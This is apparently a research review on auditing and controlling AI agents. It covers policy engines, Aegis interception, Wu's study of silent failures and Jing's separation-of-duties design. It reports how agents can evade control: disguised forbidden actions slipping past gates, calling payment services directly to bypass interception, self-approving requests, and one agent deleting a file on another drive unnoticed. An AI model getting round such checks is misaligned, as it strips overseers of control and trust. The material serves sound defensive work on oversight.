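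Finding the step that caused a failure was harder still. GPT-5.5 had the highest score in the main comparison. In 45 per cent of runs it named the step that human annotators had marked, but the test was too small to show that it was better than the next three models. In later tests outside the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 named the right step in 45 to 50 per cent of runs. A shortlist would be more useful to a human auditor, since the right step was among GPT-5.5's first three choices in 67 per cent of runs and among DeepSeek-R1's in 75 per cent.

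### Which comparisons are fair

Scores are comparable within one row of the table, where every method was tested on the same task. The scores before a run (0.695) and after it (0.452) measure different things, on different data and different scales, so they don't show that auditors do better before a run.

Only the tests of checking during the run allow a fair comparison between stages, because the researchers kept the runs, labels, measure and methods the same and changed only how much of each run a method could read. A method that reads 100 per cent of a run has the same evidence as an auditor after the run.

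| Runs and method | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, all features | .813 | .816 | .826 | .819 |
| SWE-Gym, size and event counts only | .629 | .663 | .673 | .663 |
| τ-bench, all features | .642 | .628 | .644 | .665 |

On SWE-Gym, reading the last three quarters of a run hardly improved the prediction. But the researchers cut each run at a fraction of its *final* length, so the length of the whole run can be worked out from the extract. If the first quarter contains 10 steps, the run must have about 40. Failed runs on SWE-Gym tend to be shorter, so the run's length is a strong clue, but a monitor would not have it while an agent was still working. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an organisation could stop failing runs early and would learn little by waiting.

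A further test supports this explanation. The size-only method in the table could fit only a straight-line relationship between size and failure. When the researchers let it fit a curve, it reached .794 from the first quarter alone. Adding information about how the steps depended on one another then improved the score by .005, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Zhao and colleagues warn that their early results do not amount to an alarm usable on a live system.

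### Preventing a violation or finding it later

Kaptein and colleagues distinguish two modes of checking. In *prospective* mode, a policy engine controls actions in real time by intercepting each one when it is proposed. In *retrospective* mode, the engine receives logs after the actions and can only report violations, so however accurate it is, it cannot meet a legal duty to prevent something.

Prospective checking requires control over the environment in which the agent runs. A firm that uses another company's agent may receive the agent's logs but be unable to intercept its actions, in which case the firm can only check them retrospectively. An agent that can write code might also bypass interception, for example by calling a payment service directly instead of through the monitored tool.

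Before a task starts, the engine can confirm that the agent has a registered owner and purpose, and that nobody has changed its definition since registration. It can check rules about sequences of actions, such as a bank's information barrier, only once there is a sequence to examine.

The two modes also support each other. Prospective checks leave a record of each action and decision, which a later audit can use. Audit findings can determine which agents may start new tasks. An audit can deter later violations if it leads to penalties, but it can't undo past ones.

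Blocking has its own risk, which is that the engine may stop legitimate work. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of all the rules that apply to an action into one:

$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the probability that the action violates rule $j$. If the risks are independent, $v$ is the probability that it violates at least one rule. Suppose there are 20 rules and each $\pi_j$ is 0.05. Then $v$ is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 0.64. An engine that blocks every action with $v$ above 0.5 would block this one, although the action is unlikely to violate any particular rule. If the rules overlap, the true risk is lower than 0.64 and the block is harder to justify. An auditor who used the same score would only add the action to a list for review.

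Kaptein and colleagues therefore give the engine the goal of completing as much useful work as possible while keeping expected violations below a limit. An engine whose only goal was to limit violations could succeed by blocking everything.

### The time a check takes

Nian and colleagues divide the available mechanisms into three classes. They use "detect" to mean finding weaknesses before deployment, not finding violations in logs.

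| Class | When it works | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Before deployment | Find risky code, missing logs and unsigned add-ons | Show what the agent will actually do |
| Enforce | During the run | Block actions and write protected records of them | Act outside the system it controls, or reliably trace who first requested an action |
| Recover | After the run | Combine surviving records and establish who was responsible | Restore evidence that nobody captured, or protect it retroactively |

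Suppose an agent emails confidential data to a customer. A scan before deployment could have revealed that the email tool kept no structured log. A check during the run could have stopped the email and recorded the attempt. If neither took place, the auditor has only the records that remain. Nian and colleagues conclude that an organisation needs checks at all three stages, because the audit depends on the earlier two for good evidence.

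Checking every action need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues measured the delay added by Aegis, a program that intercepts tool calls, checks them against a policy and writes signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the median check adds less than 1 per cent to that time.

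The figure covers automated checks only. A call that Aegis holds for human approval has to wait until someone answers, which could take hours.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). The researchers chose the attacks themselves. Even if the 48 were a random sample of real attacks, blocking them all would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that Aegis stops more than about 94 per cent of them.

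### Failures that nobody had thought to check for

A fast check is of no use against a problem it doesn't cover. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, examined how often this happened in a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner. In eight weeks, it had 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator reported that all was well. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. (Detection took up to about seven months in Anthropic's incidents.)

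By the end of the study, the system's daily audit consisted of 827 checks on its code, configuration and current state. This differs from a review of agents' actions against a policy, but both depend on someone having written the right checks. Wu compared the audit with the first 15 incidents.

| Finding | Incidents (out of 15) |
|---|---|
| The audit, as it stood before the incident, would have fully prevented it | 0 |
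| The audit would have given a partial early warning | 2 |
| The audit missed the problem because nobody had considered that kind of failure | 12 |
| Guards added afterwards would block a recurrence | 13 |

The 12 misses occurred because no check covered that aspect of the system. Running the audit more often or more carefully would not have helped.

Two cases from the full set of 22 show how this can happen. In one, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days because the operating system denied scheduled jobs access to the disk. It also denied access to the diagnostic tools, which then returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. Nobody had thought to distinguish an empty result from a denial of access. In the other, the agent saved some notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a name that the system reserved for controlling the agent. Although every component worked as designed,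 this caused the agent to answer every message with a code that the system removed before delivery, and the owner received nothing for 13 hours.

Real-time control has the same weakness, because it can only apply rules that already exist. A retrospective audit can at least check stored actions against a rule written later, as with the retailer's new rule on email addresses.

People found about 70 per cent of the failures, mostly by noticing that something looked wrong in what the system sent them. An auditor who reads a sample of ordinary results, without a particular rule in mind, might therefore find problems that a list of checks would miss.

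Existing checks can also stop working without anyone noticing. In Wu's system, 67 checks ran no code for months and always passed. Wu discovered this by deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught and seeing the check pass.

The study included only failures that automated checks had missed, so it left out any problems that the audit caught in time. The zero in the table therefore shows that the audit missed these incidents, not that audits prevent nothing. The 13 is a lenient count, since Wu included guards that received at least half marks for blocking a recurrence.

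The study also covers a single system on one computer with one owner, who may have been unusually attentive. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, operated the system, classified the failures and wrote the paper, and no independent person checked the classifications. The percentages may well differ in other organisations. The explanation for the 12 misses is more likely to apply elsewhere, because any list of checks covers only what its writers thought of.

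One of the system's own audits also caused incidents. It could correct differences between the planned and actual job schedules, and a bug in this function created duplicate entries three times. Wu then adopted a rule that an audit may observe the system but never change it.

### Putting the auditor beyond the agent's reach

The opposite danger is that an agent changes its auditor. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, describes a design that prevents this by dividing the work among four roles:

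- A **planner** proposes an action.
- A **policy gate** allows it, refuses it or asks a person.
- An **executor** checks the approval again and carries out the action.
- An **auditor** reviews the log on a schedule and reports unresolved items.

The agent cannot write to the locations where the gate, the policy, the log and the auditor are stored. The auditor doesn't decide whether an action goes ahead, so it never reviews its own decisions. Like the grants in the email case, an approval covers specific content. It is tied to a hash of the exact file that will run, and the agent can use it only once.

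Jing tested the design on 313 cases. The table shows the results for 117 attempts to disguise a forbidden action and 54 legitimate tasks.

| Controls | Forbidden actions that got through | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that searches commands for forbidden text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A *sandbox* restricts what a program can read or change, in this case through the operating system. Adding it reduced the success rate from 30.8 to 7.7 per cent, so separating the roles accounts for only part of the protection. The sandbox also caused all six refusals of legitimate tasks, mostly because the policy allowed agents to write in some folders where the sandbox did not.

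The last row needs some caution because it comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. The model first gave a refusal rate of 20.4 per cent, which Jing corrected after finding that the model had treated five harmless read operations as attempts to write. Jing also ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five succeeded, or 7.6 per cent. None of those five was among the attacks that the model had predicted would succeed, although the overall success rate was close to the model's. In one of the five, the agent deleted a file on another drive without triggering any warning.

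Simply telling a model to obtain approval protected much less. Jing gave three models this instruction and tested them on 59 disguised actions and 30 legitimate tasks. The models let through 53, 56 and all 59 of the disguised actions, and refused at most one legitimate task. These figures count an action as let through if the model asked for confirmation, because an agent might approve its own request. The models would probably do better if an alert person answered. The sample also differs from the one in the table, so the comparison indicates only which approach protects better, not by how much.

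None of these results measures how well the auditor works, because it reviews actions after they have happened and Jing did not test how many violations it would find. The tests did show that the log the auditor relies on could lose entries. The log was complete when one program wrote to it at a time, but 9.7 per cent of entries disappeared when two programs wrote at once, and 31.3 per cent when eight did. Keeping the log out of the agent's reach protected its integrity but did not prevent these losses. Making the programs take turns solved the problem, though each write then took about 4.5 times as long.

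A long log can also slow down checks that search it. With 50,000 entries, finding the most recent approval took 164 milliseconds. Jing reduced this to less than 1 millisecond by searching from the end of the log, but finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds. With four entries per action, an organisation whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would reach 50,000 entries on the second day. A figure such as Aegis's 8.3 milliseconds is therefore hard to apply elsewhere without knowing how much the check had to search.

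### What mistakes cost at 10,000 actions a day

Suppose a firm's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 violate a rule. The firm has a filter that catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant actions. (The firm and all its figures are invented.) The number of false alarms is

$$9{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 100.$$

The filter wrongly flags about 100 compliant actions a day. If it runs before each action, it blocks them, which may leave a customer waiting for a refund. If it runs afterwards, auditors spend time reviewing them needlessly.

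At Aegis's measured error rate of 1.2 per cent, the firm would wrongly block about 120 of its 10,000 actions a day, and at the 11.1 per cent measured in Jing's test, it would block about 1,110. The computing time matters much less, because 10,000 checks at 8.3 milliseconds each take 83 seconds in total.

To compare the two approaches, the firm also has to consider the harm from the eight violations that the filter catches. Blocking prevents that harm. An audit lets it happen and may limit it later. Let $b$ be the cost of a wrong block and $r$ the cost of a needless review. Let $I$ be the immediate harm from a violation that nobody can undo, $g$ the further harm for each day it continues, and $D$ the detection delay in days. Blocking is cheaper if

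$$100\,(b - r) < 8\,(I + gD).$$

The two violations the filter misses do the same harm either way, so they don't affect the comparison. If a wrong block costs €20 and a review €5, false alarms cost €1,500 more per day with blocking. The table shows the harm from the eight violations under an audit.

| Type of violation | Found after 1 day | Found after 30 days | Found after 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|
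| A customer record in the wrong category (€1 a day) | €8 | €240 | €1,680 |
| An account left open to unauthorised staff (€50 a day) | €400 | €12,000 | €84,000 |
| Confidential data sent to a competitor (€1,000 at once) | €8,000 | €8,000 | €8,000 |

For the wrongly categorised records, an audit is cheaper than blocking unless it takes about six months or longer. For the open accounts, a daily audit is cheaper than blocking, but a monthly one is far more expensive. For the confidential data, blocking is cheaper no matter how quickly the auditor works, because the harm is complete once the data has left.

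The calculation assumes that each violation has a separate cause. If all eight come from the same faulty instruction, there will be eight more every day until someone corrects that instruction. If an audit takes 30 days to find the fault instead of one, there will be 240 violations instead of 8.

Wrongly blocking an action can also do irreversible harm. If an agent orders urgent medicine, stopping a legitimate order could be worse than letting through one that breaks a purchasing rule. Then $b$ is far more than €20, and the firm might do better to allow the order and review it immediately.

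The firm doesn't have to treat every action the same way. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 actions are hard to reverse, such as payments to new accounts and emails with confidential attachments. If the filter can block only those actions and a daily audit checks the rest, there will be about 5 wrong blocks and 95 needless reviews a day. The firm has to keep the list of hard-to-reverse actions up to date, because a new tool's actions will get only the daily audit if nobody adds them.
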